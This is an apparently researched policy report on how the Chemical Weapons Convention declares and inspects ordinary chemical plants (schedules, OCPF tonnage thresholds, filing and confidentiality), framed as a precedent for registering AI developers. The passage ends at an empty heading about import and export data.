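# How the Chemical Weapons Convention monitors ordinary chemical plants, and whether AI developers could be registered the same way

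## The Chemical Weapons Convention and why it covers ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty under which 193 countries, called States Parties, have agreed never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, four states have not joined: Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it.

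The countries that declared chemical weapons stockpiles have now destroyed all of them, 72,304 tonnes in total. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Monitoring of civilian industry has no end date, because many chemicals used in weapons are also used in plastics, inks and detergents, and thousands of plants make or could make them. AI developers pose a similar problem, because many firms build and adapt models for ordinary purposes and a few people could misuse them. The chemical system is therefore a natural precedent to study for anyone who wants to register AI developers.

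### What counts as a chemical weapon

The negotiators defined chemical weapons by purpose instead of banning a list of poisons, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. Under Article II of the treaty, any toxic chemical or precursor (a chemical used to make a toxic one) is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

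Phosgene shows how the test works. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foams and polycarbonate plastics. The phosgene in a plastics plant's feed tank is not a chemical weapon, but it becomes one if the owner intends to fill shells with it. The test also covers quantity, so a firm that claims a peaceful purpose still fails if it holds many times more phosgene than its process could use.

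The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says the broad definition was meant to cover unknown and future toxic chemicals as well as known ones, so the ban applies to a newly invented nerve agent without an amendment to the treaty. The drafters had a model in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which uses a similar formula. However, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* points out that the 1972 treaty has no verification provisions. Its negotiators believed that a ban on biological weapons did not need elaborate ones.

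Inspectors can identify and weigh the chemical in a drum, but they cannot inspect its owner's purpose. To make verification practical, the negotiators therefore had to single out particular chemicals as especially dangerous, as Ian Kenyon explains in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000). They put these chemicals on three lists, called "schedules", in an annex. Governments and inspectors use the schedules to determine what to monitor. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, so a chemical that appears on none of them can still be one.

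### Article VI and its four categories

Under Article VI, titled "Activities not prohibited under this Convention", countries keep the right to make, use and trade toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, they declare certain activities and accept inspections of them. How much they declare and how often inspectors come depend on the category of chemical.

| Category | What belongs in it | Examples | Routine monitoring |
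|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no peaceful use, and their key precursors | Nerve agents, mustard gases, ricin | Strict limits on production; systematic inspection |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with weapons potential and some legitimate uses, but no large commercial production | Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor and also a solvent in printing inks | Detailed declarations; an initial inspection of each larger site, then further ones |
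| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with weapons potential that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine | Declarations of production; inspection of randomly selected sites |
| No schedule | Other carbon compounds, when a site makes enough of them | Much of ordinary organic chemistry | A short annual listing; inspection of randomly selected sites |

The Schedule 3 chemicals show why the treaty could not simply ban the ingredients. Armies used hydrogen cyanide as a weapon in 1916. Today it is a raw material for nylon and acrylic plastics, and mining companies use its salts to extract gold. Triethanolamine is a precursor of one of the nitrogen mustards, but it is also used in shampoos, detergents and cement additives. A ban on either chemical would have affected many people who have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

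The last row of the table is unusual because it covers plants for what their equipment might be able to make, even if everything they sell is harmless. The treaty calls a site in this category an "other chemical production facility", or OCPF. It is a plant site that makes more than a set yearly tonnage of "discrete organic chemicals" that appear on no schedule. A discrete organic chemical is, broadly, any identifiable carbon compound, apart from carbon's oxides and sulfides and metal carbonates. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The OPCW describes OCPFs as facilities that "may be capable of manufacturing chemical weapons-related materials".

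### Who does the work

The OPCW has three organs. All States Parties sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year and takes the main decisions. A 41-member Executive Council manages business between sessions, and each region gives some of its seats to the countries with the most significant chemical industries. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors.

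None of these bodies regulates companies directly. The treaty binds states, and each state has to pass its own laws to make violations a crime, collect data from private firms and let inspectors in. It must also designate a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. The explanatory text of India's legislation, on the legal database Indian Kanoon, lists the duties of its Authority, which include collecting data, checking declarations for accuracy and completeness, negotiating the terms of inspections, coordinating the visits and protecting confidential information. India also proposed compulsory registration for anyone whose activities are relevant to the Convention, which went beyond declaring sites to The Hague. Similarly, Kenyon mentions that some states found it useful to license the production and transfer of scheduled chemicals.

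### How unlisted plants came into the treaty

Inspection of any kind was the main obstacle to a treaty for years. In the 1970s the Eastern bloc rejected intrusive on-site inspection, the West demanded it, and the neutral states proposed declarations. The United States proposed a full draft treaty in Geneva in 1984, but it limited short-notice inspections to facilities that governments owned or controlled. The negotiators came to consider this inadequate, since a private plant could make a weapon just as a state plant could. By October 1987, the Government of Canada's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987) included the civilian chemical industry among the sites the future Technical Secretariat would inspect, alongside stockpiles and weapons factories.

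This needed the industry's consent in practice, if not in law. Chemical firms range from multinationals to workshops with a handful of employees, most of them are private, and in some countries compulsory access raised constitutional problems. According to Kenyon, industry leaders had decided early on that they had to be seen to support the treaty for the sake of public relations. They worried most about losing trade secrets. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that hosted the talks, arranged informal meetings with national and international industry associations, and in September 1989 Australia hosted a high-level conference of governments and industry in Canberra. To protect trade secrets, the final text lets most plants state the quantities they make only in wide bands, and it includes an entire annex on confidentiality. It also helped that inspectors from the International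 Atomic Energy Agency had been visiting civilian nuclear plants for years.

Another safeguard came from trial inspections. Britain carried out six at highly security-sensitive sites and in 1990 presented a set of techniques called "managed access". The host may cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. Britain devised these techniques for challenge inspections, which one state demands at short notice because it suspects another. The 1992 drafts extended them to OCPFs, so the owner of a plant that is not under suspicion can also limit what inspectors see.

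None of this settled which plants the system should cover. Many chemical plants can make a wide variety of products with the same reactors and pipes, so a treaty that covered only the makers of listed chemicals would miss factories able to switch to making them. But data from so many ordinary plants might overwhelm the inspectors and be of little use. Kenyon records two ideas for a compromise. One was a fourth schedule, which would have named further chemicals whose production capability might pose a threat. The other was a list of processes, such as esterification and fluorination, with a duty to declare any site that used them.

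A fourth schedule would presumably have had the same weakness as the other three, which cover only the chemicals their authors thought of. A list of processes would have come closer to the real concern, capability, but would have required firms to reveal something about how they make their products. The negotiators instead chose a cruder and more open-ended rule: a site must be declared if it makes more than a certain tonnage of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, with a lower threshold if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Those three elements are a rough proxy for relevant know-how. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur.

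### The compromise of 1992

In June 1992, negotiators had agreed on most of the treaty but still lacked consensus on four subjects, including other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The chairman of the negotiating committee wrote his own solution into the draft and defended it in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He summarized the opposing positions by their catchwords. Some delegations wanted a "deep and narrow" system, others a "broad and shallow" one, and others "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities".

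The chairman chose broad but shallow verification, as much for reasons of trade as of weapons. Developing countries wanted industrial states to end their export controls on chemicals, and could cite the treaty's Article XI, on free trade and cooperation. The chairman expected any loosening of those controls to keep pace with the confidence that industry verification produced. Leaving most of the industry outside verification would have weakened the case for loosening them. He also doubted that anyone could settle the practical questions in advance, and he did not want to accept the minimum everyone could agree on just because the argument had gone on so long.

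To win acceptance for the broad coverage, he made substantial concessions elsewhere. The tonnage that triggers a declaration is high. Inspections concentrate on plants that make phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine compounds, and access is limited. The Schedule 3 rules are also lenient. They cover firms that produce the chemicals but not the much larger number that buy and use them, and they set inspection thresholds near the top of the range under discussion. The Conference on Disarmament's explanatory note links the exemption for users to a dispute over the lists. Some delegations wanted six chemicals removed from Schedule 3, while others thought two of the six, both nitrogen mustard precursors, belonged on the stricter Schedule 2. The two stayed on Schedule 3, and the chairman asked delegations to judge that outcome together with the exemption.

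The largest concession was to delay inspections of OCPFs. Declarations would start at once, but inspections would begin in the fourth year after entry into force, unless the Conference of the States Parties decided otherwise in the third year. By then the Conference would have a report from the Director-General on how the other industry rules had worked. The sceptics thus had a second chance to stop the inspections, but they would need a Conference decision to do so.

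The wording on OCPFs then hardly changed between the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) of 22 June and the revised text of 10 August, also the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The Schedule 3 rules changed more. The August text ended the lowest reporting band at 200 tonnes instead of 100, matching the inspection threshold. It also newly required states exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the treaty to obtain a certificate of their end use. The chairman had deliberately left such rules out in June, on the view that the general ban on assisting a weapons programme was a sufficient basis.

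The Conference on Disarmament sent the treaty to the United Nations on 3 September 1992. The final version has the same open-ended category, the same limit on the number of inspections per country and the same fourth-year clause. The sceptics did not use the second chance that clause gave them. Kenyon reports that the Conference of the States Parties decided in 1999 to go ahead, which opened OCPFs to inspection from the spring of 2000.

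The resulting rules place a small burden on many plants. An OCPF's entry in the annual list gives its name, owner and address, its main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants on the site and a broad tonnage band. Its chance of being inspected in any given year is small. According to the OPCW, the Technical Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, or roughly 170 a year across all four categories. The chairman had wanted a system that was "not excessively ambitious in its verification goals", one that built confidence steadily and did not try to catch violators. A government that suspects a particular plant has to request a challenge inspection.

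## Which plants must declare: chemical categories and tonnage thresholds

Whether a site must be declared to the OPCW depends mainly on how much it makes in a year. Parts VIII and IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, which cover Schedule 3 chemicals and OCPFs, set two thresholds for each kind of site. A government must declare any site that passes the declaration threshold, and the OPCW may also send inspectors if the site passes the inspection threshold.

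| Product | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 3 chemical | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical, last year or expected next year | More than 200 tonnes in aggregate at the site |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) | More than 200 tonnes in total at the site last year | The same 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled DOC containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (a PSF chemical) | More than 30 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant last year | More than 200 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant |

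The figures are simple, but firms and governments often misapply them. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), last revised in 2022, has several pages on the usual mistakes, most of which involve the terms used with the figures, such as "production", "plant" and "discrete organic chemical". The handbook does not bind States Parties, but it collects the decisions and shared understandings that have built up around the treaty text.

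### Production, plants and plant sites

The treaty defines production as the formation of a chemical through a chemical reaction. Diluting, blending or purifying a chemical is "processing", and turning it into a different chemical is "consumption". Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs declare only production. A company that buys a pesticide's active ingredient, mixes it with a solvent and bottles it may well call itself a pesticide producer, but under the treaty's definition it produces nothing. Some such companies end up on the list anyway. The OPCW attributes a large share of its unnecessary OCPF inspections to misreadings of the declaration rules, including this one.

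The declaration rules for Schedule 2 chemicals are stricter. They apply to processing and consumption as well as production, cover the previous three years, and start at 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical.

A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building containing one or more production units. A plant site is one or more plants at one location under one operational control, including shared facilities such as offices, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. A chemical works with six production buildings would normally be one plant site with six plants. Two unrelated neighboring firms in an industrial park would each have their own plant site.

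Governments declare plant sites and the OPCW inspects them, but the 30-tonne thresholds apply to output at an individual plant. Someone filling in a declaration therefore has to know where one plant ends and the next begins, and the OPCW lists confusion over this among the most common problems with OCPF declarations. It generally advises treating a building with several equipment set-ups as one plant with several units.

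### The Schedule 3 rules

Schedule 3 has 17 entries: four toxic chemicals, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, and 13 precursors. A site must declare if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of any one of them in the previous calendar year, or expects to in the next. Expected production doesn't count for OCPFs, which go on the list only after a year above their threshold.

Whether a site is open to inspection depends on its combined output. NACWC's *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*, a summary from India's National Authority, repeats the treaty's awkward wording that inspections apply to sites that make over 200 tonnes "aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical above the declaration threshold of 30 tonnes". The most natural reading is that a site adds up its output of the listed chemicals, leaving out any chemical at or below 30 tonnes. On that reading, a site that makes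 150 tonnes of one chemical and 80 tonnes of another totals 230 tonnes and is open to inspection. A site that makes 190 tonnes of one and 25 tonnes of another is not open to inspection, because only the 190 tonnes count.

The Conference of the States Parties later filled two gaps. One concerned chemicals that a plant makes and uses up within the same process, without storing or selling them. In 2004 the Conference decided that making such a chemical counts as production if the chemical is stable enough that the plant could have isolated it. Otherwise, a plastics manufacturer that makes phosgene and consumes it on the spot could have argued that it had none to declare.

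The other gap was mixtures. Only the net weight of the listed chemical counts, so 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40% triethanolamine counts as 40 tonnes. But since a decision in 2000, mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical need no declaration. A thousand tonnes of a 31% mixture therefore counts as 310 tonnes, while the same amount of a 30% mixture counts as zero. The same cut-off applies to the less dangerous part of Schedule 2. For the more dangerous part, the exemption stops at 1%, or at 10% for sites that handle small amounts.

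A government must also declare any site that made a Schedule 3 chemical for weapons purposes at any time since 1 January 1946, whatever the quantity or concentration.

### Discrete organic chemicals

The definition of a discrete organic chemical excludes carbon's oxides and sulfides, metal carbonates, and compounds containing only carbon and a metal. It still covers some substances that a chemist would call inorganic, such as sodium cyanide.

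Polymers are not DOCs, so the category excludes most finished plastics. The small molecules used to make polymers usually are DOCs, however, so a site that sells only plastic may have to declare because it makes its own starting material. States Parties have never agreed on the boundary between a small molecule and an "oligomer", a short chain that also falls outside the definition. The OPCW recommends drawing the line at three repeating units.

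A site has to add up its DOCs carefully, because many products are made in several steps and each step may form a new carbon compound. For a multistep process within one plant, the site counts only the final product, or the last intermediate that is a DOC if the final product isn't one. If one plant makes an intermediate and another plant on the same site turns it into a DOC, the site counts both quantities.

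Suppose a firm makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and turns it into 150 tonnes of product. If it does both steps in one plant, its total is 150 tonnes and it has nothing to declare. If it does the second step in a separate plant on the same site, its total is 270 tonnes and it must declare, even though the chemistry is identical. The threshold is a rough measure of how much chemical manufacturing a site does, not of how dangerous the site is.

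### The exemption for hydrocarbons and explosives

Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. Hydrocarbons are compounds of any size that contain only carbon and hydrogen, so the exemption covers much of oil refining and basic petrochemical production.

The treaty exempts a site only if it "exclusively" produces hydrocarbons or explosives. These chemicals are still DOCs, and the exemption applies to the whole site, not to individual plants. If a petrochemical works also makes any amount of another DOC, it loses the exemption, and all of its hydrocarbons then count towards the 200 tonnes. According to the OPCW, some National Authorities and site staff had assumed that hydrocarbons never count, so they declared the wrong number of plants or the wrong output.

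OCPFs also have no equivalent of the 30% rule for mixtures. A DOC counts at any concentration.

### Why phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine have a lower threshold

The negotiators used these three elements as a rough sign of relevant know-how. Schedule 3 has a similar slant, with ten of its 13 precursors containing phosphorus or sulfur. If this chemistry is of more interest than organic chemistry in general, it makes sense to require declarations at a smaller scale, and the drafters set the threshold at 30 tonnes instead of 200.

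The PSF test is a crude measure of relevance. It depends on which elements the product contains and ignores how toxic the product is or how the plant makes it, so it covers many ordinary medicines and pesticides. A firm can apply the test by looking at a molecular formula, but sites still sometimes report sulfuric acid as a PSF chemical, even though it contains no carbon and so cannot be a DOC.

The lower threshold, 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical, mostly adds sites that must be declared but that the OPCW has no right to inspect routinely. Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows inspections at two groups of OCPFs: every site with more than 200 tonnes of DOCs in total, and every site where a plant made more than 200 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. But PSF chemicals are a subset of DOCs, and the OPCW tells sites to include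 them in the total. A site in the second group is therefore nearly always in the first group too, which makes the separate inspection rule for PSF chemicals nearly redundant. Any exceptions would come from the way multistep processes are counted.

The 30 tonnes must also be of one chemical. A plant that makes six different PSF chemicals at 25 tonnes each produces 150 tonnes in total but is below both declaration thresholds. Small multipurpose plants are more likely to have this kind of output than large single-product ones, although the OPCW considers multipurpose plants more relevant because their operators can switch them to other chemicals more easily.

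### Ranges and product codes

Sites in these categories report their output only as a range. Total DOC output falls into one of three ranges, with breaks at 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. Output from each PSF plant falls into one of four, because the lowest range is split at 200 tonnes. The lowest range for Schedule 3 chemicals runs from 30 to 200 tonnes.

Because the ranges break at 200 tonnes, the OPCW can tell whether a plant is above or below an inspection threshold without learning its exact output. It learns very little else from the ranges. A site that makes 1,100 tonnes of DOCs files the same answer as one that makes 9,900 tonnes, so a site could increase its production eightfold without changing its declaration.

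An OCPF also does not have to name its chemicals. It describes its main activities with product group codes, which the OPCW adapted from an international classification of traded goods. Sites used to choose codes for the goods they finally sold, which could be misleading because a site might make a declarable intermediate but sell something else, or sell a chemical product without carrying out any reaction. The OPCW now asks for codes that describe the production that makes the site declarable. This makes it easier to spot sites that should not have been declared. The codes also affect which sites the OPCW inspects.

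### Does fermentation count as synthesis?

The rules for OCPFs require a site to count the DOCs it "produced by synthesis", a phrase that the Schedule 3 rules lack. States Parties have disagreed since the 1990s about whether this includes biologically mediated processes, in which enzymes or organisms such as yeast and bacteria carry out the reactions. Breweries, bioethanol plants and many makers of vitamins and antibiotics use such processes.

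In 1997, the Conference of the States Parties decided that biological production counts for chemicals on the schedules. A year later, it asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board whether the same should apply to unscheduled DOCs. The OPCW's *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2016) quotes the Board's broad view that the rules should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". States Parties did not adopt this view, partly because nobody knew how many sites it would add, so the OPCW set out to ask them how many.

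The OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017) shows that the 32 countries that replied were already applying the declaration rule differently. Twelve said they declared sites regardless of the type of process, although four of them made exceptions for products such as alcoholic drinks or for processes such as fermentation. Seventeen said that the type of process did matter. Some of these counted only traditional chemical synthesis, others exempted food and animal feed, and one defined DOCs by customs codes. The other three countries did not answer the question. Identical plants in different countries can therefore have different obligations under the same sentence of the treaty.

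The survey also shows why governments hesitated. Respondents estimated that the Board's reading would add 2,904 sites that make food and drink and 182 that make biofuels to a list that now has about 4,600 OCPFs. It would be hard to defend using inspectors' time on breweries and wineries. These sites also usually make one product on dedicated equipment, so they are of little interest by the OPCW's own standards.

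But without food, drink and biofuels, the increase would be only about 60 sites, including pharmaceutical plants, which warrant more attention than distilleries. The respondents also reported that their fermenters and other equipment were made of much the same materials as conventional chemical equipment, such as stainless steel, corrosion-resistant alloys and glass linings.

The Board's definition with an exemption for food, drink and fuel therefore looks like a way to end the disagreement with little added burden. The estimate of 60 is uncertain, since nine countries could not give a precise figure and most States Parties never replied, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion. Governments were still consulting on the question in 2024, 26 years after they first referred it to the Board.

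### Four invented sites

The four sites below are imaginary. Each did the same thing last year as it plans to do next year.

| Site | Output in a year | Must it declare? | Can the OPCW inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride; also buys 500 tonnes of thionyl chloride and repackages it | Yes, as a Schedule 3 site | No |
| B | 90 tonnes of an insecticide containing phosphorus in one plant; 60 tonnes of a herbicide containing fluorine in another | Yes, as an OCPF | No |
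| C | 40,000 tonnes of benzene and styrene; 5 tonnes of acetone | Yes, as an OCPF | Yes |
| D | 3,000 tonnes of lactic acid for cleaning products, by fermentation | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |

Site A handles 650 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals but produces only 150. The rest is repackaged, which doesn't count as production because it involves no chemical reaction. The site's production is above the 30-tonne threshold for declaration but below the 200-tonne threshold for routine inspection. The rules for "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) cover organic chemicals, so they do not apply to phosphorus trichloride, which contains no carbon.

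Site B makes 150 tonnes of DOCs in all, too little to require a declaration under the general rule. It must be declared because each of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical. The OPCW will know where the site is and roughly what it does, but cannot pick it for a routine inspection.

Site C would be exempt if it made only benzene and styrene, which are both hydrocarbons. Its 5 tonnes of acetone end the exemption because acetone contains oxygen, so the site reports an output above 10,000 tonnes. Site C is the most clearly liable to inspection of the four sites, although it arguably has the least that would interest an inspector.

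Site D is well above the 200-tonne threshold, but it must declare and is open to inspection only if its country counts fermentation as synthesis. Otherwise, it has no obligations and never appears on the list.

### How many sites the rules catch

At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities across the four categories, and 5,072 of them were open to inspection.

| Category | Declarable facilities | Open to inspection | States Parties with declarable facilities |
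|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 37 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 35 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 |

There are probably somewhat fewer than 5,502 separate sites, because a site that falls into several categories must declare under each.

OCPFs make up 84% of the total and are the most widespread category. Eighty countries have at least one OCPF, while only 35 have a declarable Schedule 3 site. The 113 States Parties without an OCPF have declared no industrial facilities.

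Only 26 of the 400 Schedule 3 sites and 176 of the 4,617 OCPFs fall below the inspection thresholds. Under the rules, those 176 should all be sites like Site B, which declare only because of a PSF chemical. In Schedule 2, the inspection thresholds are ten times the declaration thresholds and exclude half of the sites. The tonnage rules therefore have little effect on whether a Schedule 3 site or OCPF is inspected. A visit is unlikely mainly because the number of inspections is limited.

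Activity below the declaration thresholds is harder to measure, because most countries have no reason to count it. Britain is a partial exception because it collects data on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity to work out its national totals. In 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), nine British organisations made a Schedule 2 declaration for the previous year and none made a Schedule 3 declaration. Another 253 reported making, using or trading these chemicals in quantities too small to trigger a full declaration. Many of them are presumably traders and users that the Schedule 3 rules would exempt at any tonnage.

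The British list of declarants has also changed a lot while the thresholds have stayed the same. In 1998, 14 organisations declared Schedule 3 production and 153 declared DOCs. By 2025 the DOC figure had fallen to 66. Some of the decline may come from removing sites that never needed to declare, but its size suggests that much of Britain's large-scale chemical production has closed, shrunk or moved abroad.

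In 2023, 124 States Parties traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Most of them have no declarable Schedule 3 plant, so the only regular information the OPCW receives about these chemicals in those countries is national totals for imports and exports.

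## How declarations are collected, filed and corrected

Chemical firms report to their own governments, which pass the figures on to the OPCW. The OPCW's data are therefore only as good as what 193 governments manage to collect.

An imaginary British firm made 600 tonnes of a fragrance ingredient at one site last year, enough to make the site an OCPF. Early in the new year, the firm enters its figures in a secure online database run by the UK National Authority, which is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and deals with about 350 organisations a year. The entry follows the OPCW's short form for OCPFs and includes a code that identifies the site. The National Authority combines the British entries into one declaration and sends it online to the OPCW in The Hague. In 2025 it did so on 18 March.

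OPCW staff then replace the site's old entry with the new one, or add the site to the list if it is new. They match entries by site code. If the code changes when a factory is sold or renamed, one site can look like two and get an unnecessary inspection. If the staff find a possible error, they write to the National Authority, which must resolve it with the firm.

### Why firms need a domestic law

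The Convention binds only states, so a private company has no duty to fill in a form until its country passes a law requiring it to. Article VII therefore obliges every State Party to turn the Convention into domestic law.

Since 2013 the OPCW has tracked countries' progress against a minimum set of "initial measures", which apply even to countries with no chemical industry to declare. Each country's law must define the treaty's terms, control scheduled chemicals and the reporting of trade in them, prohibit what the treaty prohibits, set penalties, cover the country's nationals abroad and let ministries issue regulations. The country must also have a National Authority.

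The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position at the end of July 2025.

| Domestic law | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some implementing law | 142 | 164 | 166 |
| Law covering all the initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| No law reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |

A third of States Parties still lack a complete law, and progress has slowed. Of the 27 countries with no reported law, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft, but some drafts have been stuck for years. Somalia is the only State Party without a National Authority.

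Countries with declarable plants need further rules, for example to make firms report and to let inspectors in. In 2025, 118 countries reported full rules for OCPF declarations and another 15 reported partial ones. Only 80 countries have OCPFs, but some countries with declarable plants have yet to report any such rules. All these figures come from the governments themselves, and several have admitted to the OPCW that they have no full overview of their own relevant laws.

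Under section 22 of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the Secretary of State may send "any person" a notice demanding information that the minister has reasonable cause to think the Convention requires. The notice sets the form of the reply and a reasonable deadline. A similar notice can require a firm to keep records. Anyone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse commits a criminal offence and can be fined. The power has no minimum tonnage, so it also covers the small quantities that Britain asks about.

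In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, and the Commerce Department writes the rules that bind industry. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), Commerce published the first version of these rules on 30 December 1999, more than two and a half years after the treaty took effect.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), a firm may face administrative or criminal proceedings if it willfully refuses entry to inspectors, fails to keep required records or fails to submit a required report. Under the current State Department rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the code, the State and Commerce departments both have a role in imposing civil penalties. The 2003 edition also gives a maximum civil penalty of $11,000 per violation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Commerce uses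 to enforce the treaty's import restrictions.

The word "willfully" makes the American test harder to meet than the British one. A British firm that forgot to reply would need a good excuse, whereas American officials would presumably have to show that a firm did more than forget.

### The filing calendar

Governments file at several points in the year. These are the deadlines for activities that take place in 2026:

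| Deadline | What the government files |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 (90 days before the year) | Planned production at Schedule 1 facilities |
| 1 November 2025 (60 days before the year) | Expected activities at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites |
| Five days before the activity starts | Schedule 2 and 3 activities that firms add during the year |
| 31 March 2027 (90 days after the year) | Actual activities in 2026, national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and an updated list of OCPFs |

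A country that joins the treaty also makes an initial declaration within 30 days.

Governments thus declare a Schedule 3 site's activity to the OPCW twice, first as a forecast and later as a result. If the site plans to make another Schedule 3 chemical, or to move into a higher tonnage range than it forecast, the government must declare the change before it happens. Many of these notices arrive late. The OPCW often learns of the change only from the next annual declaration or from an inspection, which makes it harder to plan visits.

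The Convention requires no forecast for OCPFs, so a new plant that starts up in January 2026 and makes thousands of tonnes need not appear on the list until the end of March 2027, almost 15 months later.

### Late and missing declarations

About a quarter of the countries that file declarations do so late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 countries with declarable activities that reported on 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026. Another six met the deadline with a "nil declaration", meaning they had nothing to declare. The year before, 76 countries filed on time, and the total eventually reached 101. If a similar number file for 2025, nearly 30 will have missed the deadline. Only three of them (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore) had warned the OPCW they were having difficulties, although the Executive Council asked governments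 in 2007 to give such warnings.

Of the 25 countries that filed late for 2024, 12 did so within a month of the deadline, and Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were only one day late. At the other extreme, Kuwait submitted its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, one day before the declaration for 2025 was due.

The United States and China both file every year, so their political rivalry has evidently not stopped either from doing this routine paperwork. Both met the deadlines for 2024 and 2025, and both sent their Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts for 2026 in the last days of October 2025, just in time.

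The OCPF list is more up to date than these delays might suggest, because the countries with the most plants generally file. In 2024, according to the OPCW, 96.3% of the countries with OCPFs updated their lists at least partly, and the updates covered 99.5% of all declarable OCPFs. If a government sends nothing about a listed site, the OPCW assumes that the site is still running as before. Some National Authorities had believed that leaving a site out would remove it, so inspectors visited sites that no longer needed to declare. In 2008 the OPCW recommended that governments replace the whole list every year. Most now do, which is largely why the updates cover so many sites.

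The 99.5% figure measures only whether governments updated the entries, and an updated entry can still be wrong. In 2024, inspectors visited three OCPFs that turned out not to be subject to inspection; their declarations had contained errors.

It is harder to know why a whole country has filed nothing. By March 2026, 92 States Parties had filed nothing about 2024. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, but the OPCW cannot confirm this from the lack of a filing. In the trade figures for 2023, for example, 124 countries traded in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 countries filed declarations in 2024, so at least 22 must appear in the figures only because a trading partner named them. Some of them may have had no duty to report because they traded less than 30 tonnes of each chemical. Others may have failed to collect the data.

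The OPCW has few ways to press a government that files late or leaves gaps. If an error or omission makes it unclear whether a site is open to inspection, staff ask the government to clarify and send a reminder after 60 days. If they have no answer after 90 days, they inform the Executive Council. For other questions about a country's own declaration, the Council only urges governments to respond within 90 days. A government that discovers a plant it should have declared years ago should also correct all the earlier declarations, as far as its records allow, but the OPCW finds that many send only the latest one.

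### Who can see a declaration

Firms would be reluctant to report honestly if competitors could read their declarations. Reporting tonnage in ranges keeps most commercial detail out of OCPF declarations, and national and international confidentiality rules protect the rest.

In Britain, section 32 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* bars disclosing information about a particular business while that business continues. The exceptions include disclosures made with the owner's consent, for the purposes of the Convention or the Act, or for criminal investigations and trials.

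Each government classifies the information it gives the OPCW. It can mark each field on a form as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected", depending on how much damage disclosure might do. Unmarked fields count as unclassified, but the OPCW still needs the government's consent to publish them. The OPCW shares some fields with other governments, and the forms indicate which ones.

Governments are not supposed to send confidential declarations by email, post or courier. A diplomat who brings one to OPCW headquarters makes an appointment, shows an OPCW identity card and leaves with a signed receipt. Since 2014 governments have also been able to use a secure online system, the one Britain uses, but by the end of 2024 only 66 States Parties had registered users for it.

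In some countries, the label "highly protected" triggers legal restrictions on electronic processing, which makes it harder to exchange data and correct mistakes. The OPCW has asked governments to consider this when choosing labels, and points out that a country's yearly trade total for a chemical does not necessarily reveal any company's business.

### Why importers and exporters disagree

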